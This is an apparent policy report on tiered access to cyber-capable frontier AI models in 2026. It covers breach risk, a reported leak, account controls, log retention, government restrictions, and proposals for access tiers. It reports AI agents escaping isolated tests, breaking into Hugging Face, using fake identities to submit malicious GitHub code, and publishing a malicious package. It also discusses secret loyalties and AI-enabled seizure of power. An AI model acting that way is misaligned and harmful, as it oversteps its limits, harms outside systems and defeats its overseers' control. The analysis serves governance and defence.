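Suppose N organisations hold access, each has a chance p of a breach in any year, and the breaches are independent. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

**chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

With an invented p of 1%, the risk grows quickly as a developer approves more organisations:

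| Holders | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Average number of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 40 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 150 | 78% | 1.5 |
| 190 | 85% | 1.9 |

The larger numbers of holders are realistic. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April 2026, and Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported the expansion to 150 more in June. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* gives different figures, with 111 holders at first and 50 added later. If each holder has a 1% risk of a breach, at least one breach becomes more likely than not once there are 69 holders. For 150 holders to have the same combined risk as 20 holders at 1% each, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.13%.

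Real breaches aren't independent, because organisations share suppliers. If one contractor with a 1% annual chance of a breach managed the accounts of all 150 holders, and the holders were otherwise perfectly secure, the chance of any breach would drop from 78% to 1%, but a breach would expose all 150 at once. The average would still be 1.5 exposed holders a year. In practice, holders also have their own weaknesses, so sharing a contractor adds a small chance of exposing all of them at once to the risk they already face.

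A breach also leads to harm only if the intruder notices that the stolen account reaches a restricted model, wants to attack someone with it, and succeeds before anybody closes the account. If one breach in ten ends in serious harm, the annual chance of at least one harmful breach among 150 holders is 14%. That risk has to be weighed against the benefits of giving the extra holders access. If Anthropic had stopped at 20 holders, the other 130 would have had to look for flaws in their software with weaker tools.

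### Leaks and doubtful approvals

The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview that Bloomberg reported in April started with a contractor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), members of a private online forum accessed the model with the credentials of a member who worked for a company that evaluates Anthropic's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that they used details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor, to guess where the model was located.

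Bloomberg's anonymous source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed less, saying in a statement quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. The company saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor. According to VKTR, it had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off their access, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. There is good evidence of a breach and no evidence of harm, though the claim that the group did not use the model for cyberattacks comes from the same anonymous source.

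David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen. He said thousands of people probably had access across the 40 companies, and every addition to the group made a leak more likely. Lindner also thought China must already have got in, but he inferred this from the forum's success and offered no direct evidence.

The contractor worked for Anthropic rather than for one of the approved companies, so a shorter list of customers would not have prevented this leak. A realistic N has to include the developer's own suppliers. The leak also involved failures at two companies. The group got in with the contractor's credentials, and data stolen from Mercor helped it find the model.

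Developers and governments may also disagree about which organisations to trust. In early June, Anthropic added SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, to Project Glasswing. Tom's Hardware, citing Wired, reported that the White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access and that Anthropic did so immediately. The reported concern was its parent, SK Group, whose companies have large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom itself had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024.

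SK Telecom denied having ties to China, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. The Washington Post's account came from two anonymous White House officials, and all three of South Korea's big carriers dismissed any link to the export controls that followed. US officials reportedly objected to the company's ties, not to anything it had done with Mythos. If the reports are right, Anthropic's vetting either missed those ties or judged them harmless.

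Even a trustworthy user can lose control of a strong model. When the UK's AISI tested Mythos 5 in July, the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on the public site GitHub. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Checking AISI's identity or motives would not have prevented this behaviour.

### What account controls prevent

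Each of the main controls on OpenAI's Daybreak accounts addresses a different failure:

| Control | Failure it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | A thief tricks an employee into giving up a password | An employee who misuses their own account |
| Approved projects | Someone loosens safeguards by mistake in a customer-facing product | Misuse inside an approved project |
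| Address allowlist | A thief uses a leaked access key from elsewhere | An intruder already inside the company's network |
| Ban on onward access | An approved company passes the model to people OpenAI hasn't checked | A company that breaks the rule unnoticed |

OpenAI tightened its login rule for Daybreak on 1 September 2026. Every individual in Daybreak must now use a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the user's identity at login, so a criminal can't log in with a stolen password alone.

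Approved projects protect mainly against carelessness. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, only the owner of the whole API organisation, not an employee who owns just the project, can loosen a project's safeguards.

An address allowlist blocks requests from unregistered network addresses even if the user has valid credentials, as OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* explains. The API's separate allowlist covers requests made by software but not logins to OpenAI's website. A company that wants to block the use of both leaked API keys and stolen passwords therefore needs the allowlist and the hardware keys.

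The ban on onward access is different because it is mainly a promise, and OpenAI can punish a breach only if it finds out.

Some of these controls might have stopped the April leak at Anthropic's contractor. A hardware key would have made it harder for a forum member to share a login with people elsewhere. An allowlist would have helped if the others connected from home, but not if their traffic passed through the contractor's own systems. The most direct remedy would probably have been to limit which models the contractor's account could reach, as an approved project does, because the group could not then have gained access by guessing the model's location.

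None of the four controls stops a dishonest employee who works at their own desk, on an approved project, from an approved address, and none would have helped AISI. For runaway agents, OpenAI offers a review mode that checks certain risky actions before an agent carries them out and can block destructive ones. As of August, OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers to use this mode but did not require it.

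### Monitoring and confidentiality

A dishonest employee who has passed every check can still be caught through their requests to the model, so developers want to keep requests long enough to look for patterns. But many of the customers best placed to use a strong model safely, such as banks and hospitals, want the developer to keep nothing, as it did under zero data retention, because they have legal duties to protect their data.

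Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its Fable and Mythos models is meant to catch misuse that can't be detected from a single request. The company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of jailbreaks that use hundreds of slight variations on one prompt. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives another example, stolen business accounts, which are hard to spot without a record of normal use.

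Anthropic's employees can't ordinarily read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they open one.

Anthropic knew that it might lose customers by keeping their data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic thought the danger to its business would be greatest if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule, and OpenAI did not adopt one.

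In August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its strongest models and add a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
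2. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related requests.
3. If they find any, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the underlying conversations.

The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them. OpenAI requires organisations to set up Private Safety Processing before they use GPT-6-Cyber with zero data retention, so the model doesn't run without this monitoring.

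Anthropic moved towards a similar design in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. The arrangements differ most in who looks at a flagged conversation:

| Arrangement | Where the data is | Who reviews a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer's staff |
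| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers | The customer, while OpenAI sees the category and severity |

Leaving the review to the customer works well against account theft, because a customer such as a bank wants to know when someone has stolen its account. It can also catch a dishonest employee, provided the reviewer doesn't report to that employee. But it fails if the organisation itself is dishonest, since the reviewers work for it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to handle the queue of alerts. That takes staff, and a small company might neglect it.

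OpenAI's system gives the company some chance to act against a dishonest customer, but a category and a severity may not be enough to judge a security team fairly. An authorised test of a client's network looks much like a real attack, and the evidence that the client agreed to it may be in material OpenAI can't see.

An AI developer's customers cannot easily spot an attack spread over several of them. If a thief divides a project between stolen accounts at two banks, each bank's reviewers see only half of it, so the developer's automated systems would have to connect the halves.

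Retaining requests is also risky, because a month of them from security teams could describe hundreds of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. In *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) describes a reported intrusion through third-party software. The intrusion shows that suppliers are a weak point for developers as well as for their customers, although business systems are not the same as stored conversations or the model itself. If each customer holds its own records, a thief has more places to try but gets only one company's secrets from each.

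Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready, customers who keep zero data retention on the Fable models can use it only for their internal business applications. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company can withdraw zero data retention in response to misuse.

### Whether identified users are easier to control

Supporters of restricted tiers can reply that a few identified users are easier to watch and hold responsible than millions of anonymous ones. The SK Telecom case supports them, because Anthropic knew whose access to revoke and did so at once, whereas people it bans from the public tier often return within days under new names. An approved organisation also risks losing its contract, damaging its reputation and being sued.

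Good monitoring can reduce risk as much as limiting the number of users, so a developer that monitors its users well can approve more of them without increasing the risk. If Anthropic caught nine in ten breaches before they did any harm, the annual chance of a harmful breach among 150 holders would be 14%, the same as the chance of any breach among 15 unmonitored holders.

The April leak suggests that monitoring doesn't always work well. The forum's members had reportedly been using Mythos Preview for two weeks when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access, which suggests but doesn't prove that its own monitoring hadn't found them first. At the time, the model had only about 40 official holders.

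A developer can know which organisation is using its model without knowing which person is. Anthropic can easily identify Microsoft, for example, but it relies on Microsoft to know which employee is using the model and why. Someone who steals access is even harder to hold responsible, because their activity appears under a trusted name, and they face fewer filters than an anonymous member of the public would.

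OpenAI has chosen to approve far more people. SiliconANGLE reported in April that the company was aiming for thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of security teams. If 1,000 account holders each had a 1% annual risk of compromise, at least one breach a year would be practically certain, so OpenAI has to plan for compromised accounts and limit what each can do. Its tiers set some of these limits. Individuals get standard safeguards on the newest models, and GPT-6-Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes that restricted release to concern about what the model could do in the wrong hands.

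The reply therefore applies best to organisations that might misuse the model deliberately, because they have the most to lose from being identified. It applies less well to theft and carelessness, which depend on how well an organisation protects itself rather than how much it fears punishment.

### Developers' own staff and agents

Developers' own employees are the highest tier, with access to the most capable models. They can use a model months before anyone else, often while its release safeguards are unfinished, and they also run AI agents that use it. The Anthropic engineers who produced a working attack overnight, without any security training, were in this tier.

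In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later wrote that the incident involved no model it planned to release soon. Models the public never had can therefore cause harm regardless of the safeguards on the public tier.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own tests for similar incidents. It found that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations during tests that were supposed to run in isolation. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one model got into a live database and another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded.

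Anthropic already had the records that revealed these incidents, but it started this review only after a competitor's announcement. Incidents in customers' data could also go unnoticed, since storing requests for 30 days helps only if a person or an automated system examines them in time.

Account controls do little about this kind of failure, because the agents were working for the company that owned the accounts. The relevant protections are isolation from the internet, checks on what an agent does and a quick way to stop it. OpenAI advises its Daybreak customers to use isolated environments and to test their boundaries regularly. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* also describes a model trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. This training is useful, but the isolated environment still has to contain the model if it ignores those limits.

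This risk exists even without restricted tiers, since a developer has to build and test a model before releasing it to anybody, but restricted tiers may prolong it. If a developer holds a model back for longer, its staff and agents keep using that model while few outsiders can examine it. Sharing the model with approved evaluators helps find problems sooner, but AISI's test shows that the evaluation can itself go wrong.

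An AI developer knows who its employees are and can record everything its agents do, so it should be able to watch them more closely than it can watch any customer. But it has commercial reasons to keep testing and to describe its own incidents mildly. Outside review addresses that conflict of interest, and Anthropic said after its July incidents that it planned to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

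## Who is left out and who decides

Organisations without access to a restricted model depend partly on those that have it. If a vetted bank finds a flaw in shared software and reports it, a hospital without access may eventually get the fix. Developers chose the vetted organisations largely on their own until June 2026, when the US government began to intervene.

### Unequal protection

Suppose the bank uses Claude Mythos 5 to find a flaw in a free software library, ready-made code that thousands of programs include. The bank reports the flaw, the volunteers who maintain the library write a fix, and the hospital's supplier passes it on in an update. After installing the update, the hospital is as safe from that flaw as the bank is.

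But the hospital is exposed for longer. The bank can protect itself the day it finds the flaw, for instance by switching off the affected feature, while the hospital has to wait for the volunteers and then for its supplier. Attackers can study the published repair while the hospital waits for the supplier. The bank also searches only the software it uses, so perhaps nobody with access to Mythos will ever examine an appointment system that a local firm wrote for three hospitals.

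Better protection for banks could also send criminals towards hospitals. Guerette and Bowers found that crime often doesn't move when a project protects one place, but an extortion gang can choose its next victim from anywhere in the world.

Giving the hospital its own access would have limited benefit, because repairs take staff. In a hypothetical example, Mythos finds 300 flaws in a bank's systems and 300 in a small clinic's, and one worker can fix three a week. The bank's 50 workers finish in two weeks, while the clinic's only worker needs 100. If open-weight models catch up with Mythos after five months, the clinic will have fixed about 65 flaws by then. A supplier that sent the clinic finished repairs would help it more than a Mythos account would. The clinic may also lack basic protections such as secure logins and resistance to phishing, which RUSI fears will get less attention as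 governments concentrate on the most advanced models.

### Who has been admitted

By June 2026, Anthropic had given at least 160 organisations access to Mythos Preview, starting mainly with large technology and security companies. OpenAI also approves individuals and subsidises access for smaller defenders.

A volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone still gets limited help from OpenAI's newest models, because OpenAI generally loosens the models' safeguards only for organisations. Maintainers also have to deal with the flaws that other people find using AI models, so giving more people access to look for flaws without paying for repairs would add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

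In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 30 days to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found and help distribute fixes.

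The clearinghouse suits the clinic's problem better than access does because it could reduce the work the clinic has to do itself. But the order reserves no places for small operators, depends on money Congress has already provided, and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

Organisations outside the United States had uncertain access to Mythos during the year. Anthropic announced wider access on the same day as the executive order, and RUSI interprets the announcement partly as an attempt to make amends with Europeans. SK Telecom gained access but soon lost it, reportedly at the White House's request. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations.

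### The US government steps in

The June order also gave the government a role in deciding who uses new models first. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can then voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

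Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited technologies essential to national security, and the company understood that officials were worried about a reported bypass of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complied but objected to the process. It thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that sets out a transparent, fair and technically grounded procedure.

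Export-control law may not have fitted the order well. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. But Commerce's export bureau has said that potential access isn't enough to count, and according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, a user has only potential access to a sensitive answer the model hasn't generated yet. Commerce could in principle have classified the models themselves as controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

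Lutnick relaxed the order in late June. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a small group of approved defenders were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of Mythos users more than the classifiers on Fable.

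OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the same time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but OpenAI instead released it to a small group of partners at the government's request. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports roughly 20 partners, none of whom OpenAI had named. Quartz (2026) reports that the model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity drew officials' attention, and that the Commerce Department's CAISI evaluated it. Concern about hacking had been growing in Washington since Anthropic warned about Mythos in April.

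OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest way to a general release. However, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company says that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and partners abroad.

This delay probably did little harm. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, and vetted defenders could use GPT-5.5 in the meantime. The delay was also short compared with the four to seven months by which closed models have led open-weight ones in hacking. The precedent matters more. The June order describes government access before release, but Quartz notes that officials went further and decided who could use GPT-5.6. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing companies one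 by one with "No law. No process. No oversight."

### The rules in December 2026

The administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models in early August and has kept the text private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the contents from people who attended meetings about it:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either.
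- The government reviews a model for 30 days before release, preferably in a nearly finished form.
- Officials must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does.
- Open-weight models are exempt, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.

The exemption leaves a large gap. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that a voluntary arrangement was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Their Chinese developers have little reason to seek Washington's approval.

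Outsiders also can't tell who qualifies for early access. Fortune (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry don't know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that officials may have good reasons to withhold parts of it. Publishing the tests, for instance, could show an attacker which abilities worry the NSA, but the criteria for choosing a trusted partner seem much safer to publish.

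Four measures have shaped access this year, and only one of them ever bound a developer:

| Measure | Force on developers | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Voluntary | In force |
| Export-control order, 12 June | Compulsory | Lifted |
| Review framework, August | Voluntary | In use, but unpublished as of October |
| Accord with six AI companies, September | Voluntary | First deadlines set on 3 December |

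The accord concerns how companies run themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's subjects. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies have until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor might examine how a company vets its users, but no reported part of the accord lets a rejected hospital appeal.

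Critics doubt that the voluntary measures are voluntary in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that Commerce's action against Anthropic showed every other developer what might happen if they refused. The think tank concedes that the action may have been legitimate. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted the request to limit GPT-5.6. It said that cooperating was the fastest route to a general release, which implies that officials could have delayed the release. This is only one case, and OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but a company can take account of what happened to a competitor without being explicitly threatened.

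### The UK institute loses access

The UK's AISI had tested Anthropic's models before release until Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) reports that this was the first time the institute had been excluded, and that similar US organisations did get the model.

A possible explanation emerged later that month. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Asked why the US should go first, the official said, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic said it was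 working with the government to widen access, including to partners abroad.

The official's reason justifies a short delay better than an exclusion. A US agency may want to repair its own systems before others learn what a model can do. But AISI tests models so that developers can fix problems before release, and its findings come too late for that if it gets a model only after launch. AISI had also been one of the most productive testers of Fable 5's safeguards.

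AISI could not insist on access because it has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). According to an October report in The Telegraph, cited by Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the White House has since changed its mind and will again allow British officials to test advanced American models. No public test yet shows how well this works. When AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a restricted model in November, it used Mythos 5, which predates the dispute.

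### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

Louise Marie Hurel wrote RUSI's analysis in June, while Fable 5 was still suspended. She accepts that developers have good reasons to tier access, including the need to vet experts and control where they use a model. She objects to tiers that lack shared standards, published criteria or any recourse for people denied access. She expects such tiers to lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture, and some evidence on each has emerged since.

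Fragmentation means that every developer and government sets its own terms. Hurel reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have or how much freedom it gives them. She contrasts the American order, whose threshold is classified, with the EU's AI Act, which gives officials published powers to request information and evaluate models. But the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term.

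Her description still fits. Anthropic mostly divides permissions by subject and OpenAI by level of approval, while the White House objected to a company that Anthropic had approved. It is less clear whether these differences do harm. A security team rejected by one developer can try another, whereas a badly written common standard would shut the team out everywhere. Evaluators suffer more from the lack of a standard because they can't replace one model with another. AISI would learn little about Mythos 5.1 from testing GPT-5.6.

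**Exclusion** was Hurel's most accurate prediction. She warned that countries other than the United States would be left outside, and three months later Anthropic launched a model for US organisations only. The claim that exclusion pushes countries towards open-weight or national models has weaker support. Her examples include:

- Latam-GPT, a Latin American model
- SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and Falcon in the Middle East
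- a planned "fully sovereign" British model, with partners including BAE Systems and Thales UK
- Singapore's national AI programme, which builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen

Most of these projects began too early to be reactions to the restrictions of 2026. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February, two months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and SEA-LION and Falcon first came out in 2023. Governments already wanted models that handle local languages and don't depend on foreign companies. The British plan is more recent, but a project of that size takes longer to arrange than the few days between the June order and Hurel's article. Traffic data from June also don't show a clear shift caused by the suspension.

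The suspension may still have strengthened the case for projects already under way, because it showed that a foreign customer could lose a model overnight. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, expects American limits to help Chinese developers sell abroad. That is hard to test because no country kept access to serve as a comparison.

A national model also doesn't replace a restricted one. A Chilean hospital could use Latam-GPT to summarise records in Spanish, but that wouldn't give it Mythos's ability to find flaws. For security work, the hospital would be more likely to use GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its attackers can also use.

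Hurel uses **capture** to mean that governments can shape what companies offer because each company negotiates alone. Early access can also benefit a company commercially by bringing it closer to government contracts. Anthropic had little leverage in such talks because the Pentagon had already labelled it a supply-chain risk.

Events since June partly support her. OpenAI limited a launch because officials asked it to, and Anthropic appears to have held a model back from AISI on request. But officials seem to have pressured the companies more than controlled them, since both have objected publicly, Anthropic is suing over the Pentagon's decision, and OpenAI got its general release within two weeks.

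Shared standards might not prevent capture. If officials and the largest developers agree on them in private, the standards could protect those developers from smaller competitors. Smaller and open-source developers were generally left out when the White House previewed its framework to selected companies, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Publishing the standards therefore matters as much as applying them uniformly.

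### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that concentrated access to advanced AI could allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize a country. In the past, anyone who tried needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and those people could refuse. AI that outperforms humans across many fields could do their work instead.

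Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build systems with secret loyalties that security tests miss. A few people could also have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain enough power to take control. Only the third danger directly concerns model tiers. It grows if AI speeds up AI research, because the leading project could then pull further ahead of its competitors.

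The argument about exclusive access needs four conditions. Approved customers meet few of them, but the people who run AI companies and governments come closer:

| Condition | Approved customers | Developers' leaders and senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's abilities would help someone seize power | Partly, in hacking | Partly, and they see stronger models first |
| Few others have access | No, many organisations do | Often, before release |
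| Others can't catch up in time | No | Not so far |
| Outsiders can't see or stop misuse | Mostly no, since the developer can | Partly |

An advantage in hacking would help a plotter spy on opponents or disrupt communications. But the argument depends on AI replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a plotter would otherwise need, and hacking wouldn't do that. No public evidence shows that Mythos could replace them, though it was never tested for this.

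Restricted access hasn't given anyone a long lead. OpenAI came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, and downloadable models followed within months. Anyone whose plot depended on having Mythos while nobody else had anything similar would have had very little time to carry it out.

Developers' own leaders are a harder case because they get new models well before customers do. Fable 5's limits on building advanced AI, which don't apply to Anthropic's researchers, also help preserve the kind of lead that worries Davidson and colleagues.

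The government's early access raises a similar concern. Officials may hold a model for 30 days before any other outside partner gets it, and the public doesn't know whom they favour afterwards. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving one party's national committee a new model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened. The framework reportedly requires access logs, but these would help investigators only if somebody independent of the administration could read them.

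Whether restricted tiers make a seizure of power more likely depends on the alternative. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept Mythos for its own staff, giving it to well over a hundred organisations spread the advantage more widely. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing advanced systems with several independent groups for that reason. But a restricted tier leaves the advantage in fewer hands than general release would. The choice of members also matters, because a hundred contractors who all depend on the same government would be a weaker check than twenty organisations with different interests.

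### The danger of wide release

General release would end privileged access, but it would also give attackers the model, and the people with the weakest defences would suffer most. If everyone got an unfiltered Mythos on the same day, the bank would finish its repairs in two weeks, but the small clinic would be exposed for nearly two years.

The case against wide release is strongest in biology, where defenders can't quickly distribute a fix. If a widely released model helped someone start an epidemic, countries with few doctors and hospital beds would probably lose the most people. Access to the same model as the attacker would do little to protect them.

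In cybersecurity, the case for restricting access to the most capable models weakens as open-weight models improve. Once criminals can download a model as capable as Mythos 5, keeping Mythos 5 from a hospital's security team no longer does much to hinder the criminals, but it still deprives the team of a useful tool. Developers and officials would then need another reason to keep the team out, such as doubts about whether it can protect its accounts.

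The risk that a small group could use AI to seize power is a reason to give enough independent organisations access that no small group has abilities nobody else can match. Those organisations could all be vetted, so this argument doesn't require general release. But wider access also makes a leak more likely.

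## Proposals for setting access tiers

Several researchers have proposed more systematic ways to decide who gets access to a strong model. Any such design has to cope with people who switch to other models, break safeguards, buy resold access or steal it from approved users, without shutting out legitimate defenders. Nobody has tried any of the main designs in full, so the best evidence comes from existing schemes that resemble parts of them.

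### Differential access for defenders

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, published a design for cybersecurity about a year before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls it differential access, which means shaping who can use a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Developers choose between three approaches:

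| Approach | Models it suits | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk models, including those that open-weight models already match | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk models | Vetted defenders get more than the public |
| Deny by default | Models that could give a small group the hacking ability of a nation-state | A few defenders or, at the extreme, only the developer and governments |

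Under one proposal for setting access tiers, a developer rates the model's hacking skill from 0 (none) to 6 (comparable to a well-resourced state), using its highest score on any kind of task. The developer then rates each defender on criticality, or how much others depend on it, and maturity, or how safely and effectively it could use the model. Apple scores high on both. Many energy companies are critical but immature, while a skilled independent researcher may be mature but not critical.

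A sample scheme for managed access gives the makers of major operating systems the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers get a version that will write a working demonstration of a flaw but won't plan a detailed attack on a named target. Everyone else gets a version with the standard safeguards.

IAPS wants critical organisations with weak security to be among the first to get access, but it also strongly recommends giving advanced access only to organisations that already have moderate security, oversight of their AI use and a record of resolving incidents. Many of the organisations it wants to help would not meet those requirements, so it proposes giving the model to companies that protect these organisations, such as a firm that monitors hundreds of customers' networks.

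Project Glasswing provides some evidence for IAPS's design. IAPS had suggested that a small group of major software makers use AI to find flaws in their own products, and Anthropic later set up Glasswing, which is very similar. Mozilla's record month of repairs shows that early access can help a mature defender, but it doesn't show that IAPS's ratings would pick the right defenders. IAPS also wanted research on whether attackers would respond by hacking the chosen defenders. The April leak of Mythos Preview suggests that people will at least try to reach a restricted model through the companies around it.

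### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort AI systems rather than defenders, and they want independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes to do the sorting. Identity checks and logging increase with capability:

| Tier | Capability | Identity and records | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Deliberately limited | Anonymous use is acceptable | Open |
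| Exploration | Substantial, but below the frontier | Identified users, recorded use | Open or restricted |
| Frontier | At or near the best available | Vetted organisations, full logging | Not downloadable by the public |

The body would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the stakes of the field it is used in (D), and a combined measure of declared purpose and demonstrated safety (S). The highest rating sets the tier:

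**T = max{T(C), T(A), T(D), T(S)}**

Suppose a programming model rates 2 for capability and 1 for everything else, which puts it in the exploration tier. If a company builds the same model into an agent that works for long periods and acts without asking, the autonomy rating rises to 3 and the agent moves to the frontier tier.

A further rule limits how widely anyone may offer the system:

**X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)**

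Here X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous downloads), and B is the maximum the regulator allows. B falls as capability, autonomy or the stakes rise, and increases with demonstrated safety. Toh and Jain give no values for B, so a regulator couldn't use the rule to decide whether a particular hospital should get Claude Mythos. S is also used in two conflicting ways, since a riskier purpose raises a system's tier while better evidence of safety widens access to it.

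The rule has no term for what people can get elsewhere. If someone publishes an open-weight model as capable as a restricted one, B stays the same, even though the restriction now prevents less harm. IAPS handles this better by telling developers to consider promoting access in that case.

Read strictly, the scheme could also end public access to the strongest models. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Toh and Jain leave open whether Fable's classifiers would lower its capability rating. If the classifiers don't lower it, only vetted organisations could use Fable. This would prevent the public from jailbreaking frontier models, but it would also exclude nearly everyone from using them.

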